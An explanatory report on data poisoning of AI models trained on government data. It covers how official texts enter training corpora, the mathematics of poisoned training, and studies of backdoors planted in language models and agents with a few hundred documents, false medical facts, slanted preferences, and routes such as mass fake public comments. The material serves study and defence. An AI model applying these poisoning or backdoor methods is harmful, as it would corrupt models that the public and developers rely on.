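# Data poisoning of AI models trained on government data

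## How government data becomes training data

Data poisoning is an attack on an AI model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters records so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, for example by giving a false answer on one subject. The attacker needs access to some of the data the model will later learn from, but not to the model itself, and much training data is public.

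Governments publish a large share of the public material used to train AI models. Government data means whatever a public body collects, holds or publishes, such as pages about welfare benefits, census tables, court opinions, tax files and satellite readings. AI developers, the organisations that train models, like it because much of it is free to reuse and comes from an official source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) points out that US copyright does not cover what federal employees write as part of their duties. Developers often have no contact with the public bodies whose data they use, and can copy a ministry's whole website without telling the ministry.

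### How a model learns from data

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets the parameters using a set of examples, called training data. For a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is trained to predict the next token. Given "The capital of Australia is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next in the text. If p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6.

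The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this process an enormous number of times, each time with the next batch of text.

Training does not check whether the text is true. If enough training texts have "Sydney" where "Canberra" belongs, the model reduces its loss by shifting probability towards "Sydney". The false statement is also spread across many parameters, so nobody can find and delete it afterwards as they could a line in a database.

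Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest run, and it uses broad text. Kandpal and colleagues describe it as the stage where a model learns the structure of language and gains general knowledge, from datasets that now hold trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is any later, smaller run that adjusts the same parameters on narrower data. A developer might fine-tune a "base" model, which only continues a text, on questions with good answers to turn it into an "instruct" model, which responds to requests. A public body might fine-tune an existing model on its own guidance.

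Other kinds of models learn in much the same way from other kinds of data. A weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later, and the loss measures how far its forecast is from the recorded state. Training therefore pushes the forecast toward a false temperature reading in the record, just as it pushes a language model toward predicting a false word in a text.

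### Where poisoning begins and ends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), includes data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they occur. Poisoning occurs before or during training, and it requires an attacker who changes or adds a record to influence a model's training.

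Poisoning differs from honest error in intent. A clerk who mistypes 52.6 as 25.6 in a table of police statistics does the same damage to the training data as an attacker who makes that change deliberately, and a developer looking at that one row could not tell which had happened. But an attacker can choose rows for their effect on a model and make the same change in a hundred other places, which a clerk is unlikely to do by accident. Some cases fall in between, such as a false document that somebody planted to deceive human readers and that a developer later collected by accident. The model still learns the falsehood, but on a strict definition this is not poisoning, because nobody intended to affect a model.

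Data drift is a change in the world after the data was collected. If a benefit rate rises in April, for example, a model that learned last year's rate will give the wrong one, even though the page it learned from was accurate at the time. Guidance on securing AI data from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies (NSA, 2025) treats maliciously modified data, data drift and the data supply chain (the other parties that handle the data) as distinct areas of risk. Newer data corrects drift, but it may make poisoning worse if it comes from a source that an attacker controls.

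The distinction between reading a false page and training on it has become more important as chatbots have learned to search the web. A finished model that reads a false page while answering a question may well repeat the falsehood, but its parameters do not change, so its next answer can be right once the publisher corrects the page. If a model was trained on the false page, the effect persists in every later conversation, whether or not the page still exists. In a related attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read on a user's behalf. The NIST taxonomy lists this separately from poisoning. A single altered government page could mislead both current models that read it and future models that are trained on it.

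### Five kinds of data and four routes

Government data reaches models through web crawls, bulk downloads, licensed sharing with named partners, or training inside the agency that holds the data. The route depends mostly on the type of data.

| Kind of government data | Examples | Usual route into a model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Guidance on benefits, visas or taxes; announcements | Web crawl |
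| Published datasets | Tables of statistics; collections of laws, debates and court opinions | Bulk download |
| Administrative records | Tax, benefit, health and licensing files | Licensed sharing; training inside an agency |
| Sensor and satellite readings | Weather observations; satellite images; output of physics detectors | Bulk download; training inside an agency |
| Submissions from the public | Comments on proposed rules; patent applications | Web crawl or bulk download, once the agency publishes them |

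A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, releases its crawls for anyone to use, and many developers start from its archive. Kandpal and colleagues call the public internet the default source of pretraining text. They wanted only text in the public domain or under an open licence, but they still searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots to find some of it.

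The government portion of the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection from 30 sources, is an example of bulk download. The team took more than 2.7 million documents from GovInfo, the US Government Publishing Office's service, including issues of the Federal Register (the government's official journal), transcripts of congressional hearings and budget reports. They added regulatory documents from Regulations.gov, millions of patents and patent applications, 6.7 million court cases, and the debates of the UK Parliament. Then they filtered the whole collection, removed duplicates and adjusted the weight of each source. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on the result, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, which performed about as well as Meta's similarly sized Llama 1 and Llama 2 models.

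The source of these documents and the date they were collected both matter for poisoning. Only the GovInfo and Regulations.gov documents came through a government interface. The patents came from a dataset that Google maintains, the parliamentary debates from a project named ParlParse, and the court opinions from two collections, the Caselaw Access Project and Court Listener, which had drawn on law libraries and other databases. A developer who trains on "government data" may therefore be training on somebody else's copy, which the publisher's security does not protect. The team collected most of the documents in late 2024, so a correction that an agency made in 2025 would not have reached the corpus.

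These official collections also include text written by people outside government. Private applicants write patent applications, which a government office then publishes. Regulations.gov carries comments from the public on proposed rules, although the Common Pile's description of that source covers only the documents that agencies themselves published.

Similar corpora exist in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources, with legal and political texts among its seven domains. KL3M, a three-terabyte corpus, has a much larger share of government text than the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues describe it as made up almost entirely of government documents.

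Administrative records seldom appear in such collections because they are full of personal details, but some models do learn from them under tighter conditions. Researchers in Denmark used national labour and health registers covering about six million people to build life2vec, a 2023 model that predicts events in people's lives. Statistics Denmark gave them controlled access to the registers.

### Web pages and datasets in language models

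Most developers do not disclose their training data in any detail, so it is hard to know how much a given government source contributed to a given chatbot's training. Majithia and Simperl, two researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tried to find out from the outside. Their paper, *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (2024), describes one experiment on government web pages and another on data.gov.uk, the UK government's portal for its datasets.

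Researchers wanted to know what a model would lose if it had never seen certain web pages. Retraining it without the pages would have been too expensive, so they used unlearning, which is roughly training in reverse. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the loss on a chosen set of texts rises at each step, while the loss on a second, "safe" set stays about the same. The chosen set was about 20 pages on British welfare, all of which were in Common Crawl before April 2024. More than half were about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The safe set came from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law.

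They did this with five small models: the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2B, and the instruct version of Qwen 2.5 3B. Each model answered 18 questions about British welfare and one control question about US welfare, before and after unlearning. Majithia marked the 190 answers by hand against the text of the government pages.

Fluency barely declined, and answers to the control question did not get worse. Knowledge errors (wrong amounts, missing conditions, invented rules) rose by 42.6% on average across the five models. This figure is the increase in the number of errors, not the share of answers that were wrong, and one answer can contain several errors.

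After the unlearning, answers about mental health support for veterans barely changed, while answers about how Universal Credit interacts with Child Benefit got much worse. Majithia and Simperl suspected that this was because other websites covered some topics better than others. For each question, they counted how many of the first ten non-government results on Google could answer it, and found that the more of them could, the less the unlearning damaged the model's answers. They interpret this to mean that models depend most on government pages when few other sites cover the subject.

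That is plausible, but the experiment's design allows another explanation. Universal Credit and Child Benefit accounted for 15 of the pages in the unlearning set, and mental health support for the armed forces for one. Some of the difference may reflect how much text on each subject was used for unlearning. Unlearning a page is also not equivalent to never having seen it, since it can suppress a fact that the model learned elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that government pages matter to language models, but I would not rely on 42.6% as a measure of how much.

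The second experiment tested for recall. Majithia and Simperl picked five datasets from data.gov.uk: smoke alarm ownership, police stop and search rates, injuries to rail workers, deaths from air pollution in London, and an index of farm costs. They tried to get Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to produce a published figure from each. Base models received an unfinished line to complete, in four different wordings, one of which imitated a row of a spreadsheet file. Each wording was tried with zero, one and five earlier values as hints. Instruct models received only the question. That makes 13 attempts per dataset for each model family, or 195 in all.

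Five of the 195 attempts succeeded. The sentence reporting this total is garbled and, read literally, means that the models failed five times, but the paper describes almost all the tests as unsuccessful. Majithia and Simperl concluded that data.gov.uk is not a data provider for AI. One likely reason is that the portal's figures are mostly in downloadable files, which crawlers handle less well than web pages.

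The study's conclusion is stronger than its test supports. The test included two well-known figures as controls, the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population, and only Llama could produce them. Since the method could not get even the UK population from Gemma or Qwen, it reveals little about whether either model trained on rail injury data. A model can also train on a table without memorising its individual numbers. The Open Data Institute's companion report concludes more mildly that the UK government provides data for AI in some regards and not in others.

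Both experiments are two years old and used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but their results fit what is known about how developers collect text. Government material reaches general language models mainly through web pages, and secondarily through bulk collections of official documents. An attacker who changed one figure in one downloadable table would have little reason to expect a chatbot to repeat it.

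### Specialised models and the Genesis Mission

A model built for a narrow scientific task can learn almost entirely from one dataset. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model it published in 2023, on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, offers ERA5 for download. Unlike a general-purpose language model, such a model has no large body of news articles and forum posts in its training data to dilute an error in the dataset.

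The largest plan to train models of this kind on government data is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared computing platform and directs it to use federal scientific datasets to train "scientific foundation models", large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field. The data is to come from the department's own laboratories, other agencies, universities and approved companies. The order also provides for data-use and model-sharing agreements with outside partners and sets security requirements for their access.

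Genesis combines training inside an agency with licensed sharing. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reports that the department and its national laboratories lead 87 of the projects, and that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to the American Science Cloud, which links datasets, models and supercomputers. One laboratory project, Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridFM 2.0, aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours.

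A year in, the Genesis Mission is large but unfinished. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions, with 20 agencies participating. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) gives the number of agencies as around 15. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing and access to models. Congress has not yet passed a 2027 budget for the programme, and both chambers rejected the White House's request of $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

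Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that a "huge amount of effort" is still necessary to make existing datasets ready for AI. Fermilab (2026), the US particle physics laboratory, explains that raw output from instruments and detectors often lacks the structure and descriptions that training requires. Its own data platform stores datasets from Genesis projects and prepares them for training. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team* describes automated and human-guided steps that turn raw data into usable resources, with a record of origin meant to stay with each dataset. These steps can catch errors, but they also give more people and programs the chance to alter correct data, and every project that uses the shared copy would inherit the changes.

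## How poisoned records change a model, and how many it takes

Suppose a disaster agency publishes 200 records of past flood claims, averaging $10,000, and a developer uses them to train a model with one parameter, the average, which it predicts for every future claim. If an attacker adds four false records of $110,000 each before training, the total rises from $2,000,000 to $2,440,000 and the number of records from 200 to 204, so the model predicts about $11,960 instead of $10,000. Fewer than 2% of the records are false, but they raise every prediction by almost 20%.

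The developer could limit the damage by capping values before training. If the cap is $20,000 and no genuine claim exceeds it, the four false records count as $20,000 each and the model predicts only about $10,200. But some real floods lead to very large claims, and a model trained on capped values will underestimate them.

Suppose the developer instead wants a separate prediction for each district, and one district has only 20 of the 200 genuine records, again averaging $10,000. If the attacker puts all four false records in that district, its prediction rises to about $26,670, while the predictions for other districts stay the same. The four records do much more damage here because only 20 genuine records offset them, rather than 200. Even with the cap, the district's prediction would still rise to about $11,670.

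### The general formula

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give a version of this arithmetic for models with many parameters. Let ε be the poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. The model then trains on the mixture (1−ε)·clean + ε·poison, and its loss is the same mixture of two losses:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ)

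Here θ is the model's parameters, L_clean is the average loss on clean records and L_poison is the average loss on poisoned ones. Let θ₀ be the parameters that training would have reached on clean data alone. A small amount of poison shifts the parameters away from θ₀ by about

−ε H⁻¹ g

The symbol g is the slope of the poison loss at θ₀ minus the slope of the clean loss, which is zero there. It has one entry for each parameter and measures how strongly and in which direction the poisoned records pull the parameters. H is the curvature of the clean loss at θ₀, or how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the shift large in directions where the clean loss curves little and small where it curves sharply. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters down the slope.

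If the parameters move a small distance δ from θ₀, the clean records contribute a slope of about Hδ to the training loss, which pulls the parameters back, and the poisoned records contribute a slope of about εg. Training settles where the two slopes cancel, at Hδ + εg = 0, which gives the formula δ = −εH⁻¹g.

In the flood example, the loss on a claim of y dollars can be written as ½(θ − y)², which has slope θ − y and curvature 1. At θ₀ = 10,000, the false records have a slope g of −100,000, and ε is 4/204, so the formula gives a shift of +$1,961, as before. Capping the values shrinks g to −10,000. Putting the false records in the small district raises ε to 4/24.

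Halder and colleagues also derive how the shift affects accuracy on clean data. Since θ₀ is already the best point for that data, a small shift away from it does little damage, and the damage grows with ε². Halving the poison rate should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. This holds when ε is small and the clean loss is smooth, with a well-defined lowest point. Large language models do not fit these conditions well, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum and the loss is almost flat in many directions. For these models, the formula can indicate which factors matter but cannot predict the size of the damage.

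### Four kinds of effect

Poisoning can have four kinds of effect on a model, which differ in how widely the model's behaviour changes.

| Effect | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Makes more errors on all kinds of input | A weather model forecasts less accurately everywhere |
| Error on chosen cases | Makes errors on the inputs the attacker picked, and few others | A claims model overestimates one district |
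| Shifted belief | Treats a false or slanted statement as more probable whenever the subject comes up | A chatbot gives a wrong condition for a benefit |
| Backdoor | Misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger | A screening model approves any application that contains a certain phrase |

A model's "belief" here means whichever of several statements it rates as most probable. The categories overlap, since a shifted belief is also an error on chosen cases, but they help in deciding what to test. Ordinary accuracy tests can reveal general degradation, but any test that omits a backdoor's trigger can miss the backdoor.

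*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared general degradation with backdoors in the same small models. Khan and Abusaqer trained three kinds of image classifier on 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and did the same with pictures of clothing. In one set of runs, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the pictures a random wrong label. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a common method, fell from about 90% to 83% on the digits. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

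In the other runs, the researchers stamped a small white square on the same shares of pictures and relabelled them all as one class. Accuracy on unmarked digits never changed by more than 1.2 percentage points, and on unmarked clothing it never fell by more than 3.3. But when they stamped the square on new pictures, the models put between 97% and 100% of them in the attacker's class. The random forest, which wrong labels had affected least, was among the easiest to backdoor. The lowest poison rate tested was 5%, so the experiment does not show whether a lower rate would have worked.

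Both of these attacks used false labels, which a careful reviewer could notice, but poisoned records can also have correct labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines "clean label" poison as altered records that a human labeller would still judge to be labelled correctly. For example, in a set of satellite images labelled "forest" or "farmland", an attacker could add a faint mark to some of the forest images. Every label would still be correct, so a reviewer who compared each image with its label would find no errors. But a model trained on these images may learn to link the mark with forest and later classify a marked field as forest.

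The distinction between falsely and correctly labelled poison is less clear for language models, because their training text has no separate labels. The next token acts as the label, so a false sentence resembles a false label. True sentences that an attacker selects to give a one-sided account are closer to correctly labelled poison.

Fendley and colleagues also point out that nearly all the research is about text that attackers insert or substitute, and very little is about deletion. This gap matters for government data because an attacker who removed the lowest flood claims would also raise the average, without leaving a false record for anyone to find.

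### Wrong doses from a small dataset

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) gives some of the clearest numbers on poisoned predictions. It covers linear regression, a simple type of model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of known facts. One of its datasets included 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The models predicted each patient's weekly dose from information such as demographics, genes and other medicines.

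The researchers treated the attack as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned records together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned records that make the resulting model as wrong as possible on clean data. Records chosen by solving both problems together do much more harm than random mistakes, because those partly cancel out.

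In a model using LASSO, a common form of linear regression, a poison rate of 20% changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. At a rate of 8%, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the training data and the training method. Poison built from a different sample of records usually worked about as well.

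Poisoning 8% or 20% of a web crawl would take an enormous number of records, but in a small dataset it takes few. Jagielski and colleagues sampled 1,400 patients and trained on a third of them, so a rate of 8% meant about 40 false records. A later paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), also studied warfarin dosing and found that a rate of only 2% could cut the number of patients who would receive an acceptable dose by up to 22%. Both studies were simulations, so no patient took a dose chosen by a poisoned model.

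### Backdoors from 250 documents

Most researchers used to describe attacks on language models by their poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. A typical experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, which in a corpus of a trillion tokens would mean a billion tokens of planted text. Large models therefore looked safer than small ones, because developers train them on more data and an attacker would have to plant more text.

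*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in what were then the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

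The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

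With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. With 100, it did not work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The results were similar even though the poison rates differed by a factor of more than 20. Changing the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference, so the larger models' greater learning ability cannot fully explain why the backdoor worked at a lower poison rate.

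Souly and colleagues then tried another behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a separate test, they introduced the poison after about a quarter, half or nearly all of the original training. Four batches of poisoned text, and so four updates of the parameters, were enough regardless of how much clean text had come before.

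The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

When the researchers continued training the German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after the poisoned batches, the backdoors did slowly weaken. How quickly they weakened depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier batches, but the researchers tested only three arrangements, too few to establish a rule. The main experiments did not test whether a backdoor survives later fine-tuning.

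The figure of 250 counts only documents that are already in the training data, and many planted documents would never get that far. It also comes from tests of one very simple behaviour, in models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The researchers tried 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between, so the true threshold for this behaviour could be well below 250. A more complicated behaviour could take far more than 250 documents.

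### More complicated backdoors

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried the harder task of planting a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. After the trigger, the agent was supposed to run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through several stages of clean training before testing it. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

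Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Both triggers worked less often in the smaller models.

The team then reduced the amount of poison, using the rare trigger and the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training data, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for a much stronger effect, but the results are not fully comparable because Hu and colleagues tested their models after further clean training. The 1.4% also comes from a single run, and results varied a lot between runs. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned,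 one run reached 20% although the average of three was 10.5%. A run with 20 times the smallest amount of poison succeeded on only 0.8% of prompts.

These results make it doubtful that 250 documents would be enough for every behaviour an attacker might want. They also show that a tiny poison rate can leave a detectable trace even after extensive clean training. Every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, so the results do not show that the required number of documents grows with the size of the corpus.

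### General degradation and the poison rate

Halder and colleagues studied how poisoning affects a model's ordinary performance. They trained language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on filtered web text mixed with different amounts of poison. The poisoned texts were imitation chats in which a trigger was followed by either gibberish or French. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same design and number of tokens, then compared their perplexity on clean text.

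The damage approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, so 0.05 means that perplexity is 5% higher than in the clean model. ε is again the poison rate, and C and a are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how steeply the damage falls when an attacker uses less poison. If the poison rate falls to a hundredth of its original value, the damage falls to a ten-thousandth with a = 2, to a hundredth with a = 1, and only to a tenth with a = 0.5.

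The smooth theory behind the shift formula implies a = 2, but the fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues prove that no smooth theory of this kind can produce such exponents. They suggest that the exponents arise because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, which are few enough for poison to compete with.

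To show how this could work, they solved a simplified regression model exactly. Its records fall into many categories, much like the flood districts, and a cap limits how much any one record can count. A high cap keeps more of the information in rare, extreme records but also gives poisoned records more influence, so the best cap depends on the poison rate. When each category has only a few clean records, one poisoned record can distort a whole category, and the poison rate mostly determines how many categories are distorted. If clean records are plentiful in every category, they dilute the poison in all of them.

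The exponent is q/(q+2) when there are few clean records per category and 2 − 2/q when there are many, where a higher q means that extreme values are rarer. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Small amounts of poison therefore do relatively more harm when clean data is scarce. Simulations of the simplified model matched these predictions. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that in real language models, the limited length of training acts as the cap.

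### Why count matters for backdoors and rate for degradation

Halder and colleagues used poisoned texts much like those of Souly and colleagues, with a trigger followed by gibberish or another language. But they measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, whereas Souly and colleagues looked at what the models wrote after the trigger.

Planting a backdoor is like adding false records for a flood district that has no genuine ones. Four false records would set the district's prediction at $110,000, whether the agency had 200 genuine records for other districts or 200 million. Similarly, if a trigger never occurs in ordinary text, no clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, so adding more clean documents does little to weaken the backdoor.

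The shift formula leads to the same conclusion. The clean loss hardly depends on how a model responds to the trigger, so H is close to zero in the directions that control this response. Almost all the curvature there comes from the poisoned documents, and both this curvature and their pull are proportional to ε. The two factors of ε cancel, so the point training moves toward doesn't depend on the poison rate. But each update moves the parameters only a little, so whether the model gets there depends on the number of poisoned documents it trains on.

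One result from Souly and colleagues supports this explanation. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the models needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that learning depends on the number of successive updates that include poison, and putting more poison in each batch means fewer such updates for the same number of poisoned examples. The explanation is incomplete, though. Training on clean data after the poison weakened the backdoors, so ordinary text must have some effect on the parameters involved, even when it doesn't contain the trigger.

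Performance on ordinary text depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned, because clean and poisoned documents push the same predictions in different directions. That share affects the average loss and therefore the parameters that training converges to. A thousand gibberish documents may matter in a corpus of a million but be negligible in a corpus of a billion.

The evidence that degradation depends on the poison rate is weaker. For a given model and length of training, Halder and colleagues could raise the rate only by adding more poisoned records, so the rate and the count rose together. Their results fit the claim but do not rule out that the count also matters. A proper test would hold one fixed while changing the other, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors.

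If the explanation is right, growing datasets protect models against general degradation but not against simple backdoors. An attacker would need more poisoned text to make a model worse at everything as the dataset grew, but wouldn't need more to make a rare trigger produce gibberish. A larger crawl might even offer more places to plant that text.

### False facts and slanted preferences

A false statement about a real subject falls between these two cases, because some clean documents will usually contradict it, but far fewer than the whole corpus.

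In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how poisoning changes a model's preference between rivals such as Boeing and Airbus. They wrote short texts favouring one of the two and mixed 40 of them, repeated many times, into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They tested how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statements with the names swapped. Without poison, the models did so slightly more than half the time.

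Graf and colleagues report their results by poison rate, but their larger models trained on more text, about 40 tokens per parameter. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens that each model saw:

| Model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
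| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 points |

In this order, the shifts rise steadily and then level off at about 19 points. At the same rate of 0.001%, the large model shifted almost four times as much as the small one. The number of poisoned records therefore seems to describe these results better than the rate does, although the larger models may also have learned more from each repetition. Either way, a bigger corpus seems to have given little protection, perhaps because very little ordinary text compares the two companies so directly. Fine-tuning on clean conversations later removed most of the shift in the largest model.

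The best-known study of false facts concerns medicine. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government's patient safety website, describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a widely used collection of text, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Eric Oermann leads the team. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers.

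The medical misinformation made up one training token in 100,000, about six times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up for the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. The results are hard to compare directly. Harmful medical answers do not need a trigger, so ordinary users could receive them, but the misinformation also had to compete with whatever accurate medical text the dataset contained.

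The study also found that the standard public tests for medical language models did not detect the poisoning. One likely reason is that a broad medical exam has few questions on any particular subject, so a model can learn falsehoods about one treatment and still get a normal score. The team built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models.

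Evidence is mixed on whether government information is more exposed to poisoning when few other sources cover the same subject. Majithia and Simperl's unlearning experiment suggested that models rely most on government pages in those cases, where little would contradict a false page. But *Layer of Truth* (2025), which tested false facts in continued pretraining, reports that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones. In one example, a model that had correctly answered "puck" began to answer "ball".

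This result may partly reflect how the experiment measured change. If a model initially gives a common fact a probability near 1, that probability can fall further than the lower one it gives an obscure fact. The result is still a reason not to assume that obscure rules are the easiest to falsify. No experiment has yet directly compared common and obscure facts using government pages.

*Layer of Truth* also reports that the models' answers changed in sudden jumps. When all the additional training text was poisoned, the models' preferences visibly changed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. A developer who checked a model's answers partway through training could therefore find them all correct shortly before they changed.

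## How outsiders can place false data in public sources

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned records directly into the training data. An attacker who works for neither the publisher nor the developer has to get them there through a public source. The attacker can do this without breaking into an agency's central database, by sending the agency material it has to accept, taking over a web address it no longer maintains, or changing a page just before somebody copies it.

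### Comments, complaints and reports

Anyone can comment on a rule that a US federal agency proposes. The agency generally has to consider the comments, but it does not have to check who sent them. When George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center reviewed a test version of Regulations.gov, commenters could stay anonymous and organisations could use software to submit comments in large batches. Agencies publish most of the comments they receive.

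The best-known abuse of this openness came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press summary of the state's investigation, reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated over 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million.

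Checking that the commenters existed would not have been enough, because real people's names were used without their consent. One advertising company working on the industry campaign claimed that over 1.5 million people had agreed to have comments filed in their names. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, the company had copied about 1.4 million of those names and addresses from stolen records posted online. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies paying for the campaign had direct knowledge of the fraud.

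The campaign's organisers wanted to give a regulator political cover, and nothing suggests they were thinking about AI models. But the fake comments are still easy to obtain. Stanford RegLab, a research group, offers the text of nearly 24 million comments from the FCC proceeding in a consistent, machine-readable format. RegLab downloaded them in early 2019, two years before the attorney general's report, and does not mention removing the fakes in its description of the dataset.

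Comments on other rules are almost as easy to get. Regulations.gov holds about 27 million items, but its programming interface lets each user fetch only 1,000 an hour, so downloading everything would take about three years. Moravian University's *22 million public comments on proposed federal rules are now openly accessible* explains how a professor and his students got around this limit by pooling donated access keys. They also extracted the text from PDF attachments. The government added a bulk download feature of its own in September 2022, according to Schroeder (2022), in *Bulk Data Download is here on Regulations.Gov!*

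It is less clear whether developers train on these comments. Kandpal and colleagues took only agencies' own documents from Regulations.gov. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) lists the site as a source for the KL3M corpus on the grounds that US government works have no copyright. A private citizen's comment is not a government work, so the project's rule seems to exclude it, but the list of sources describes the content only as "regulatory materials".

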